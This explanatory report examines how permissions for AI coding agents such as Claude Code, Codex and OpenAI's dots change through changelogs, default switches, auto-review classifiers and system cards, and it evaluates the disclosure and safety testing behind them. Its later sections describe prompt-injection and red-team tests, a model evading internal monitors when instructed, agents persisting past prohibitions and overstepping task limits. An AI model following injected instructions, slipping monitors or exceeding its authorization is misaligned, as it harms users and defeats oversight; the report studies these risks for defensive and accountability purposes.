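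The limit on messages between sessions changed even faster. Claude can use these messages to pass work or findings from one Claude Code session to another. The 9 November release raised the limit for desktop sessions from 10 messages to 20 before Claude had to wait for the user. Version 2.1.323, first recorded on 13 November, raised it to 100,000, which in ordinary use is effectively no limit. Both changelog entries give the old and new numbers, so anyone who finds them can see the size of the change. But the second is in an even longer list and looks no different from the first.

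### Settings that an organization sends

Some changes affect who approves later changes. Managed settings are rules that an organization sets for its members' use of Claude Code and that members can't override. An administrator can deliver them through Anthropic's servers. On 31 October, Anthropic announced that settings delivered this way now "apply without an approval prompt" for people on Team and Enterprise plans.

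This lets an organization tighten its rules without waiting for each employee to accept the restriction. But if managed settings loosen the rules, the employee loses a prompt that would have told them the agent on their computer was about to change. The changelog line doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also announces that Claude Code rejects any stored copy of the settings that it can't verify. The changelog lists these changes immediately before a cosmetic one, which displays a keyword in rainbow colours in the chat box.

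Anthropic kept some form of the approval dialog but stopped showing it when an organization only enables a plugin, according to an entry that Releasebot recorded on 3 December. A plugin can contain MCP servers and scripts, so this change removed another point at which an employee might have noticed new tools.

Anthropic also added restrictions in this period. On 30 October it introduced an optional setting that blocks Claude Code's file-writing and editing tools from changing files outside the working folders, in every permission mode. The changelog entry lists three tools, which do not include shell commands, though these can also write files. In the same release, Anthropic tightened permissions for all users, so that Claude's file tools need the user's approval before editing the local copy of an organization's server-managed settings.

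On 6 November Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude Code deny any tool call that would have raised a prompt, then carry on with the task. It is meant for people who would rather have an action fail than wait. The setting changes *r* from 2 to 3 for every such action and, according to the changelog, covers the agent's helpers as well as the main session.

Other notes about tightened permissions are too vague to act on. According to Releasebot's copy of the notes for a mid-November release, some `cp` and `mv` commands now ask first, auto mode stops some shell commands that ran before, and some tool calls in bypass mode now need approval. The notes don't specify which commands or calls. Anthropic may have left out details that would help attackers target people who had not yet updated. But a company can't tell which of its automated jobs will stop, and may find out only when one fails.

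### Weekly digests

Anthropic also publishes weekly digests that explain a few selected changes. *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) covers versions 2.1.158 to 2.1.165, with four highlighted features and 11 shorter items under "Other wins".

Two of the four highlights change the rules for approving actions. One lets customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services opt in to auto mode. The other makes Claude Code ask before writing files that can run code, such as scripts that run when a terminal opens, even in the mode that otherwise accepts edits automatically.

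The digest is much easier to use than the changelog, and ten minutes a week would be enough to follow it. For the second change, it lists several of the protected files, the version that introduced the protection, and the one mode in which it doesn't apply. It also links to the full list of protected files in the documentation.

This digest is less complete than the changelog. It has 15 items for as many as eight versions, whereas the release of 9 November alone had 29 visible lines and dozens of folded ones. Anthropic does use digests for important changes to approval. In August, for instance, Anthropic (2026) included the date on which auto mode would become the default on some plans. But a digest contains only the items someone judged worth highlighting and links to the changelog for the rest, so readers can't assume that a permission stayed the same just because a digest didn't mention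 it.

### Labels, links and earlier behaviour

A changelog line is most useful if readers can find it, look up the details and see how the product worked before. The 9 November entry does poorly on the first two points because none of its 13 permission lines has a label or gives the address of a documentation page. It does better on the third. Five of the lines make the earlier behaviour explicit, by giving an old number or saying that something can "no longer" happen, but readers have to infer it for the other eight.

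In one line of the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.325, Anthropic announced that sandboxed commands would follow the normal permission process by default, and named the setting that would "keep running them without prompts". Readers learn the old behaviour, the new behaviour and how to restore the old one. Earlier in the year, Anthropic listed the places from which Claude Code would still read plugin options and named the one it would now ignore, the settings file inside a project. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.207* reproduces that release note.

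Changelog wording can also obscure which changes affect users' control over an agent. In notes on GitHub, Anthropic listed two changes together. One renamed the "default" permission mode "Manual" without changing what the agent could do. The other stopped Claude from continuing automatically when a user didn't answer its question, unless the user had chosen a time limit. This gave users a decision that the software had sometimes made for them. Both entries begin with "Changed", but only the first contains the word "permission".

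GitHub instead publishes dated posts in ordinary prose about Copilot, its coding assistant, each covering a single change. When it made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 available on 9 June, GitHub (2026) listed the eligible plans and where users could select the model, and directed readers to its pricing page. It also warned that, unlike the other Claude models in Copilot, this one required data retention so that Anthropic's safety classifiers could work. A changelog line has little room for such a comparison.

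The post is about a model rather than a permission, so it can't show whether GitHub is as clear when Copilot gains a new tool. GitHub states that the model works in Copilot's agent mode but doesn't describe what an agent may do there, so a customer would need to look that up separately.

A coding agent's own changelog may not include every relevant change. For example, OpenAI announced in ChatGPT's consumer release notes that Codex could use websites' own tools, so someone responsible for Codex at a company would have had to read those notes too.

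### Changes without a new version

An installed program can also behave differently without an update. The developer can use a feature flag, a switch inside the program that it sets from its own servers, to turn a feature on for everyone or for a selected group while the version number stays the same.

Anthropic documented this mechanism on 6 November, when it added an option that stops Claude Code from fetching flags, so that each flag takes the value built into that version. Companies that need predictable behaviour can use the option, but the changelog line doesn't list the flags or their built-in values, so they can't tell what they would gain or lose.

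Another changelog line that day described a change to auto mode for people who had turned off feature flags or telemetry (the reports the program sends about its use). If Anthropic's server could not check an action, Claude Code would now ask for approval or refuse, instead of relying on a classifier built into the program as before. Two people with the same version and permission rules could therefore get different results. Because the main check runs on a server, Anthropic can also revise it without releasing an update.

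Staged rollouts have a similar effect. On 16 April, Anthropic announced that a tool for running commands in PowerShell, a Windows command language, was "progressively rolling out", and named the setting for opting in or out. This is good disclosure, since anyone who wants certainty can use the setting. But the entry has no schedule, so a Windows user who did nothing could not tell from it when the agent would gain the tool.

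Sometimes a change reaches one product before another. The Claude desktop app contains its own copy of Claude Code, and Anthropic marks some changelog entries as taking effect "once Claude Desktop includes this version". One such entry, in version 2.1.319, describes a fix for a fault that caused the desktop app to ignore certain deny and ask rules for connected apps. A desktop user who read it in early November would have known about the fault but not whether their own copy still had it.

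### Documentation edited in place

Edits to documentation are harder still to trace, and even a small one can reflect an important change. Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code used to describe auto mode as the built-in starting mode for people on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It now describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for everyone who uses Claude Code 2.1.283 or later in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. The limit by plan applies only to older versions.

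This changes the default for people on other plans, and the page has no notice of the edit. Anthropic did include the version number, so readers, including those with older copies of the software, can tell which rule applies to them.

A second edit to the same entry has no such marker. The earlier text said that the classifier does not see the results of tool calls, so hostile text in a file or web page "can't manipulate it directly". The later text omits this. Anthropic may have changed what the classifier sees, moved the explanation to another page, or shortened the entry. Someone who had relied on that protection when choosing auto mode could not tell which from the glossary, and would probably not notice the omission.

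Outsiders can more easily recover the changelog's text as it was on a given date because it is a file in a public repository, and GitHub normally keeps earlier versions of such files.

### Independent trackers

Outsiders have built tools to fill some of these gaps. A program saves copies of a page or software package at different times and compares them to list additions and deletions, which a person or a language model can then summarize. Anthropic makes its documentation easier to compare by publishing the pages as plain text with a complete index.

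pricci1 (2026), in *Claude Code Digest*, does this for the documentation. The digest for 24 March drew attention to a trap in the new instructions for auto mode: an organization that wrote its own rules for the classifier would replace Anthropic's built-in rules instead of adding to them. An administrator could easily have removed safeguards while trying to add some.

But the digest mixes such findings with commentary that a comparison of pages can't support, such as the claim that pressure from large companies shaped the release. Readers must check the documentation to separate the edits from the interpretation, and by then the page may have changed again.

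Software release trackers can find changes that the developer did not announce. In early July, Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.200* (2026) compared that version with the previous one and reported new internal settings and tighter instructions for detecting exfiltration, which means sending private data somewhere it should not go. Anthropic's notes on GitHub list the renamed permission mode and the change to Claude's questions but do not mention exfiltration. Revised instructions may change which actions an agent attempts or a classifier blocks, but the text alone doesn't establish how much the behaviour changed.

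Releasebot, a site that only copies release notes, records when it first saw each entry and when it later modified its copy. It modified the entry for version 2.1.327 four days after first recording it, and the one for 2.1.333 after two days. These dates don't show whether Anthropic had revised its notes or Releasebot had corrected its own copy, but they give administrators a reason to recheck an entry they read on the day of release.

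## Announcements that an agent will ask for approval less often

A developer can let an agent do more on its own by changing who approves its actions, without giving it a new tool or folder. Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example. In Manual mode, Claude Code waits for the user's approval before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead. For an action that used to require the user's approval, *r* falls from 2 to 1.

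### From optional preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for the Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as less risky than skipping permission checks altogether, but still called the ordinary prompts "a safe default". Developers had to turn auto mode on, and administrators could disable it. Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake does less damage.

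Anthropic widened access to auto mode in spring 2026. Its *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) led with auto mode's arrival on the Pro plan. On 27 May, Anthropic added the line "Auto mode no longer requires opt-in consent" to its changelog, between entries on backup models and a keyboard shortcut. The line doesn't describe the consent step Anthropic had removed. Three days later, Anthropic added the opt-in for cloud customers mentioned earlier.

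On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. How the change affected people, and what notice they received, depended on their plan and settings. The last two rows of the table come from a 22 October update, which extended the default beyond Claude Code.

| Who | What changed | How Anthropic planned to tell them |
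|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team users with no default set | New Claude Code sessions start in auto mode | A notice in the product |
| Users who had set a different default | Nothing, unless they agree to switch | Possibly a one-time question |
| Team members whose administrator had set a default | Nothing | — |
| Enterprise, API and cloud-platform customers | Still opt-in, with a new default planned within about a month | Advance notice to Enterprise administrators |
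| Pro, Max and Team users of "most Claude apps" | New sessions start in auto mode from late October | The update itself |
| Enterprise organizations | The default changes later | An email to administrators beforehand |

According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code notice appears once in a terminal, at the top of the first session that the new default puts in auto mode. In the VS Code editor, it is a card that stays until the user dismisses it. Both versions link to the documentation. Organizations with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration for US health data still start in Manual mode.

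A user can leave auto mode for one session by pressing Shift+Tab, or permanently by setting `defaultMode` to `default`, which selects Manual mode. Administrators can set a starting mode for everyone or disable auto mode. A user's deny rules and explicit ask rules still apply in auto mode.

### What the changelog and the announcement recorded

Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), the digest that gave the date of the new default, also covered whose settings would stay the same and linked to the controls. None of the visible lines in Anthropic's changelog from 7 to 14 August mentions the new default. The closest, on 11 August, records the removal of an outdated remark about the cost of auto mode from the notice shown on first use. The collapsed lists of improvements and fixes could mention the new default, but few readers would look for it there.

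According to the documentation, the new default needs version 2.1.228 or later, or 2.1.233 on Windows. Since the change depended on the software version, a changelog could have included it. The visible entries that week covered messages between sessions and support for GitLab links, but not that new sessions would stop asking for approval before most actions.

Two later changelog entries cover how users agree to the switch. On 26 August Anthropic added an option to the permission prompts for shell commands, "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and changes the mode with one keystroke. On 28 August it delayed the offer to change a user's default until they had finished typing, so that pressing Enter to send a message could not also answer the offer. Anthropic didn't report in the changelog whether anyone had accepted by accident.

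Anthropic also edited the August announcement in place. It marked and dated the October update but left at least one other edit unmarked. The announcement's title now names the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, but *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduced it on 8 August without Ultra. That edit is probably harmless. A bigger problem is that the body still describes auto mode as opt-in on Enterprise plans, while the current documentation lists it as the starting mode on every plan. Readers can't tell from the article alone which sentences are still true.

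The October update appears at the top of an eleven-week-old article about a coding agent and doesn't name the apps it covers. Anthropic's release notes for the Claude apps have no entry about the new default in August, October or early November, so someone who uses Claude for documents and email could not have learned about it there.

Anthropic gave clear notice in the changelog for Claude Science, an app for scientific analysis. In two sentences on 21 October, Anthropic (2026) explained that auto mode was on by default and let the app run code and call connectors without asking at every step, and told users where to turn it off. The entry omits the automated check, so a reader might think that nothing reviews those actions.

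### How carefully people approve

Anthropic begins its case for the new default by noting that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which it takes as a sign that many click without reading. This is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, for example, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Better evidence comes from the plans Claude presents for approval. Users reject 39% of them, which suggests that they do read some requests.

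Many users had also loosened Manual mode themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for shell commands. By Anthropic's count, 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips most checks.

Auto mode suspends those broad allow rules while it is on, so the classifier reviews commands that would otherwise have run immediately. For these commands, *r* rises from 0 to 1. Turning on auto mode therefore expands the agent's permissions for a user who answered every prompt, but partly narrows them for a user who had allowed all Python commands.

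The main experiment compared people with the classifier directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and the dangerous command was never run.

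Testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. The remaining 110 commands got past both.

This is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands in routine prompts, and it fits Yan's experiment, mentioned earlier. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%.

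The study is less informative about people protecting something of their own, since a developer with a live database at risk may read more closely than a paid tester in a practice environment. It is also unclear how much the participants knew about the commands. They are described as professional testers in Anthropic's text but as developers in the chart caption that Willison reproduced. Anthropic didn't publish the list of commands or the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked, so readers can't tell how much work was interrupted to reach the 89%. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reported that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block.

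Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%.

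These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how risky an ordinary session was in either mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have been more experienced or used it for safer tasks. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions or any adjustment for these differences. The result is consistent with auto mode reducing harm but can't establish that it caused the difference.

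### Tests against deliberate attacks

Two outside organizations tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared the successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo retested the classifier with attacks Anthropic had not seen.

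The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that version had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier as well as unseen ones, and Anthropic did not publish a separate rate for the unseen attacks. It also cautioned that the attacks were unusually malicious by design, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

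Anthropic commissioned the second test from Trajectory Labs. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, material that the agent reads contains hidden instructions to harm the user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, which also replaces the user with an automated reviewer, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

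The test shows little about what auto mode itself contributes, because attacks on the same Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with Claude Code's checks bypassed. In Codex, the success rate fell much further, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the article came out, which could change that result.

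Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, agreed that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval. He pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack disguised as an ordinary step in setting up a project. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

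### What the evidence does not cover

All of this evidence is about Claude Code, as Anthropic acknowledges in the October update. The company used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but the article contains no results for those products. A classifier that detects destructive shell commands may be better or worse at detecting emails that shouldn't be sent.

The classifier has also changed since the tests. On 1 September Anthropic added a rule against attempts to escape containment, and on 7 October it removed a message telling Claude that a denial covered the outcome and not only the exact command. Neither changelog entry includes a new test result. On 15 October, two months after the first change of default, organizations that collect Claude Code's activity data became able to distinguish the classifier's decisions from those of permission rules, which lets them measure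 how often the classifier blocks their work.

The announcement also omits that, according to the documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This changes what Claude attempts, so counts of blocked commands would not capture it. A user who wanted fewer permission prompts might still want Claude to ask which of two databases they meant.

### ChatGPT's "Important actions"

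On 8 June 2026, OpenAI introduced App permissions, with three options for when ChatGPT must ask before using a connected app: always, before making changes, or only before important changes. OpenAI (2026) listed the change under "Fixes & improvements" in its developer changelog. The entry omits the default and ChatGPT's previous behavior, so readers can't tell from it whether ChatGPT now asks less often.

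The default for Enterprise workspaces was "Important actions", the least strict of the three settings. OpenAI's *Admin controls security and compliance for plugins and apps* defines important actions as those that could have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT. Searching a mailbox has no such effect, so under this default ChatGPT can read connected apps without asking for approval. Reading is still risky because a message may contain private information or instructions from a stranger.

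OpenAI later changed the labels, which could confuse people. "Important actions" refers to the actions that require approval, while the newer "Allow low-risk actions" refers to those that don't. The help page with the newer labels doesn't explain whether the two settings are equivalent. It lists sending an email and creating a file among actions that may need additional review. Users can't tell from the label exactly when ChatGPT will ask for approval, because that also depends on the app, the account, workspace policy and safety protections.

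As in Claude Code, the approval prompt can include an option to reduce future prompts. A user may be able to approve one action and, with the same click, allow future low-risk actions through that account. Some personal accounts also have an "Always allow" button, which OpenAI doesn't offer to members of managed workspaces. People who answer prompts out of habit could loosen their settings this way. The June changelog entry includes no evidence of how reliably ChatGPT distinguishes important actions from others, whereas Anthropic published several tests with its change.

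### Codex Auto-review

In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which lets a separate agent approve or deny requests that Codex would otherwise send to the user. These include commands that need to run outside the sandbox, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. Auto-review does not check actions that the sandbox already allows, and it applies only if the user selects it.

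Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that frequent prompts lead people to switch to full access, write rules that are too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". Anthropic made much the same case about frequent prompts later, in August.

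With Auto-review, Codex stopped for the user about 200 times less often. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped for the user in three.

In OpenAI's own safety tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent had overreached and 99.3% of those caused by hidden instructions. The second figure covers only some kinds of attack and falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not very serious. To test usability, they measured how often the reviewer approved requests that OpenAI staff had approved. It rarely blocked them, but this test uses human approval as the standard, even though they question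 in the same article how carefully people approve requests.

They also disclosed that red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, had found ways to mislead the reviewer. Auto-review isn't meant to protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor.

OpenAI's Codex documentation calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it doesn't add folders or network access. Trębacz and colleagues, also at OpenAI, write that it expands what Codex can do without human intervention. Both descriptions are accurate, but by the definition used here Auto-review is a permission expansion for anyone who selects it, since *r* falls from 2 to 1. An administrator who read only the documentation's phrase could miss this.

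The detailed documentation came after the release. According to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI published a dedicated page on 11 May, and the details had previously been scattered across changelog entries and source code comments. The page, *Auto-review*, links to the exact policy that the reviewer follows. The policy is in a public repository, so outsiders can read the rules and see when they change.

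### Who should make the choice

For someone who approves nearly everything, the evidence favours auto mode. The experiment found a large difference, and two companies independently observed users writing very broad rules to avoid prompts. Keeping Manual mode as the default would also have been Anthropic's decision, and its own data suggested that Manual mode was less safe for many people.

However, people who had chosen to bypass permission checks by default, and so had the least protection, kept that setting unless they accepted an offer to switch. The new default did apply to people who had never opened the settings, including those who read every permission prompt. The announcement gave them a week's notice, and coverage such as *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) appeared four days before the switch. Anyone who missed both would learn of the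 change from a notice in a session that had already started in auto mode.

Anthropic had good grounds to recommend auto mode, but weaker grounds to switch people to it without asking. It gave Enterprise customers longer before the change, explaining that administrators needed time to review it, but individual subscribers have no administrator to do that for them. Anthropic could have asked everyone the one-time question about switching modes that it had already built for people who had set a different default. Some would have clicked without reading, and others would have stayed in Manual mode and missed the benefit. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that many would consider a single, clearly explained choice.

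A single default also can't suit every task. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who uses auto mode for all coding but returns to manual approval when Claude reviews colleagues' work, to check each review before it goes out. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production systems. In Manual mode, approval prompts for such work appeared automatically, but users of the new default have to remember to switch to manual approval before they begin.

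## What system cards say about tools

Anthropic published its tests of auto mode in an article about the new default, but developers more commonly report safety tests in system cards. A card describes a model or product as it was at release, and sometimes after later revisions, while the tools around a model can change at any time. Anyone relying on a card therefore needs to check whether the product still has the tools and safeguards the developer tested.

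### What prompts a card

A system card usually accompanies a new model. Anthropic issued cards for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, for Opus 5 on 24 July, and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 introduces the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, then summarizes Anthropic's pre-release tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 begins with tests of whether the model could help make chemical or biological weapons, automate AI research, or cause serious harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developer or user intends.

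Permissions change on a different schedule from system cards. Claude Code switched to auto mode on 14 August, between two of these cards. The switch needed no new model, so it would not by itself have prompted a card.

System cards can contain three kinds of information about tools. They may describe the possibly simulated tools that the developer gave the model during a test. In one set of tests, for example, OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model a clock and a notional time budget of up to a year. Cards may also list the tools that customers get, such as a browser or a connection to their email. Finally, they may describe a safeguard that depends on the presence or absence of a particular tool, such as a guarantee that an agent can't reach the internet.

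A tool added after release can make a system card misleading, even if the card was accurate when the developer wrote it. The tests didn't include the new tool, and any safeguard that relied on the model not having it no longer works.

### Codex gains internet access

OpenAI released a cloud version of Codex on 16 May 2025. It worked on a copy of the user's code in a container, an isolated computing environment on OpenAI's servers. The card for this version, OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), states clearly that the agent could not access the internet. The container was online while it downloaded the code and any other software the project needed, but OpenAI cut the connection before the model took control.

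Much of the safety case depended on that restriction. OpenAI listed four risks specific to the product and cited the lack of a connection as a protection against three of them:

- A user might request something harmful. Codex could not flood a website with traffic or break into a remote system.
- Codex might make a mistake. It could not accidentally delete data from a remote database.
- An attacker might plant instructions in something Codex reads, a technique called prompt injection. Codex could not come across a malicious web page, or send the user's code to the attacker.

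The remaining risk, that Codex would claim to have finished work it had not done, had nothing to do with the network.

OpenAI also tested prompt injection in a coding environment, where the model ignored planted instructions 98% of the time. Some were meant to end the task, and others to make the model output "HACKED!". If a real attack succeeded, OpenAI expected the lack of a connection to limit the damage.

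On 3 June, 18 days after releasing Codex, OpenAI let users turn on internet access. A dated note at the top of OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Codex* (2025), announced the change and referred readers to the changelog and documentation. *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) quoted a post from that day in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged people to read about the risks carefully. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that access was off by default, and that users had to enable it for specific environments (the saved setups in which Codex works) and could control which sites Codex could reach.

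OpenAI's documentation, *Agent internet access*, was more detailed. It says users can let Codex reach only sites they list themselves, a preset list of common sources of software, or the whole internet. They can also limit Codex to the types of web request normally used for reading. OpenAI illustrated the danger with a bug report containing a command that would send details of the user's latest code change to a stranger's server. Willison thought the default was sensible but pointed out that the preset list had 71 sites, any of which might offer a way to leak data.

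This expanded permissions for users who switched access on. For them, *r* for contacting an allowed site fell from 3 to 0, because the documentation describes no approval step for individual requests. Readers could work out the resource, the operations and the default from the documentation, which is more than most of the ChatGPT release notes provide.

On 6 June 2026, a year after the change, the web version of the system card (OpenAI, 2025) still described containers with "no internet access" and had no note about the change. The PDF has its original date and no revision log. The launch post has an update note, but the security section below it still states that the agent can't access external websites.

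A system card can reasonably serve as a record of the product at launch, but this one has no note that readers should treat it that way. OpenAI's answers to three of the four risks depended on the sentence that is now outdated.

OpenAI explained the change about 15 weeks later in its next Codex card, *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), published on 15 September. It had first released Codex without internet access as a precaution while it gathered feedback. Users said they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves whether to allow it. An agent might need access, for example, to install software that the user had forgotten to include.

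OpenAI updated the description of the tools and safeguards in the new card, but apparently did not change the prompt injection test. It described the test with the same examples and reported the same score, 98%, for the old and new models. It also acknowledged in the card that network access and web search on users' own computers exposed Codex to more untrusted text, but reported no test with internet access turned on.

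| | Card of 16 May 2025 | Card of 15 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools in the injection test | A coding environment | A coding environment, with no mention of internet access |
| Tools in the product | Commands and file edits in a cloud container | The same, plus a version on the user's computer; internet access if the user allows it |
| Safeguard tied to the network | No connection while the model works | Off by default; in the cloud, the user decides which sites to allow for each project |

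Internet access was also unstable at first. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Codex missing internet access controls*, customers complained in late June 2025 that the switch for internet access had disappeared. Some reported that their older environments still had access, while others said they had lost it there too, and several could not find an official explanation. The thread doesn't show the cause or how many people were affected, but a card revised on 3 June may have been wrong again within a month for at least some customers.

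### The GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI handled revisions much better in 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, opens with a dated change log that shows which changes are corrections and which cover something new. On 9 September OpenAI clarified how some tests related to the model's training and removed a chart it thought confusing. On 22 September it corrected scores from a health test it had set up wrongly, and added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 29 September it added an appendix on dots, which it launched that day.

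The original card already included tests of tool use. In one group, OpenAI judged the model's actions as well as its final reply, including in chats with plugins connected. In another, it measured how well the model resisted instructions hidden in outside material, and the score rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

OpenAI has stopped reporting two older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models score close to the maximum. This is reasonable, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. But readers who track the safety of connected apps from card to card lose the only result labeled "Connectors", and they can't tell from the broader replacement how much of it concerns those apps.

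The card also states that OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use in its external deployment for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter page published the same day, states the same. Because the monitoring covers all tool use, it should extend to tools added later without a revision of the card. However, it is not an approval rule, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to.

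### The dots appendix

The card was more informative about dots than the consumer release note. OpenAI specified in the appendix that a dot has a browser as well as its cloud computer and connected tools, can follow up in ChatGPT or by text message, email or Slack, and can delegate work to other agents. OpenAI's release notes did not announce texting until 28 October, so a reader of the card could have learned of the feature a month before most customers did.

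The appendix gives less detail on operations and approval. It doesn't list the connected apps or what a dot may do in each. OpenAI wrote a special confirmation policy on when a dot should check with its user, and gave it higher priority than Codex gives its own, but the appendix doesn't include the policy. The appendix states that dots should avoid dealing with outside agents unless the user asks them to, but not whether a dot needs approval to send an ordinary email.

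OpenAI ran new tests and adapted or repeated older ones. The table includes the tests most relevant to tools and permissions. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

| What OpenAI tested | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails mixed with ordinary ones | New | No successful attack in 100 runs with 16,600 malicious emails |
| One malicious email, refined after each failure | New | No success in 2,638 attempts |
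| Attacks by human testers | New | Weaknesses in handling sensitive information and asking for confirmation; OpenAI changed the policy |
| A change of permission or scope during a task | New | 45 of 49 passed |
| Keeping to the limits of each task in a long series | New | 8.6% flagged in series of seven tasks, 19.7% in series of twelve |
| Misleading notifications | New | No misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks |
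| Simulated workplace tasks | Adapted from ChatGPT Work | Severe misalignment in 0.84% |
| A message board with instructions from other agents | Repeated in the dots harness | Dots followed none |
| A warning that forbids an action | Repeated with different time budgets | The model persisted in 15.0% to 17.2% of runs |

In the email tests, the automated attacker had details of the confirmation policy and the format of the dots' tools, and made up realistic senders. It tried to make dots disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. In the records that OpenAI inspected, dots often flagged suspicious requests and refrained from the risky action.

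Human testers had more success. They impersonated colleagues, marketplace websites and other agents across email, calendar, shopping and business tasks. Hidden instructions and malicious attachments generally failed, but the testers found that dots sometimes handled sensitive disclosures badly or did not ask permission when they should have. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and repeated selected scenarios. The new policy reduced the problems, even when the user had told the dot never to ask permission. OpenAI acknowledged that vulnerabilities remained but judged release appropriate because attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, plus very permissive instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce. It didn't report how many attacks succeeded, so readers can't check that judgement.

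Two of the new tests cover permission changes while an agent is working, which matter more for a dot than for a chat assistant that stops after each reply. In the first, OpenAI changed the situation partway through a task, such as by revoking a permission. Dots passed all 17 cases in which a permission explicitly changed. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. If dots actually failed 16% of the time, they would still pass all 17 cases about once in 20 attempts.

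The other test gave a dot a first task, five or ten related tasks, and then a final one. What the dot was authorized to do often changed without the user saying so, and it had to infer the limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. Doubling the number of tasks in between roughly doubled the share of runs that OpenAI flagged, a trend that a test of single tasks would not have revealed. OpenAI found no severe breaches. The flagged behaviour included carrying information from one task into an unrelated one and editing a shared document. OpenAI noted that the same thing can happen in long Codex sessions.

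In about one run in six, the model kept trying to do something that a warning had prohibited. Giving it more time did not make this worse. The model completed no prohibited actions in another test with Auto-review, which can block an action. The two tests used different tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the value of enforcement. It is still a reason to ask whether a restriction in a system card is an instruction to the model or a limit that other software enforces.

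OpenAI also tested Auto-review itself on dots' work. It took records from its own employees' dots and edited them so that an action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the sentence where the user authorized it. There were 30 cases in each of six categories, including spending money, deleting data and sending messages. Auto-review generally did well, but less so when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action. OpenAI also ran it on 5,000 unedited requests to see how often it would interrupt normal work.

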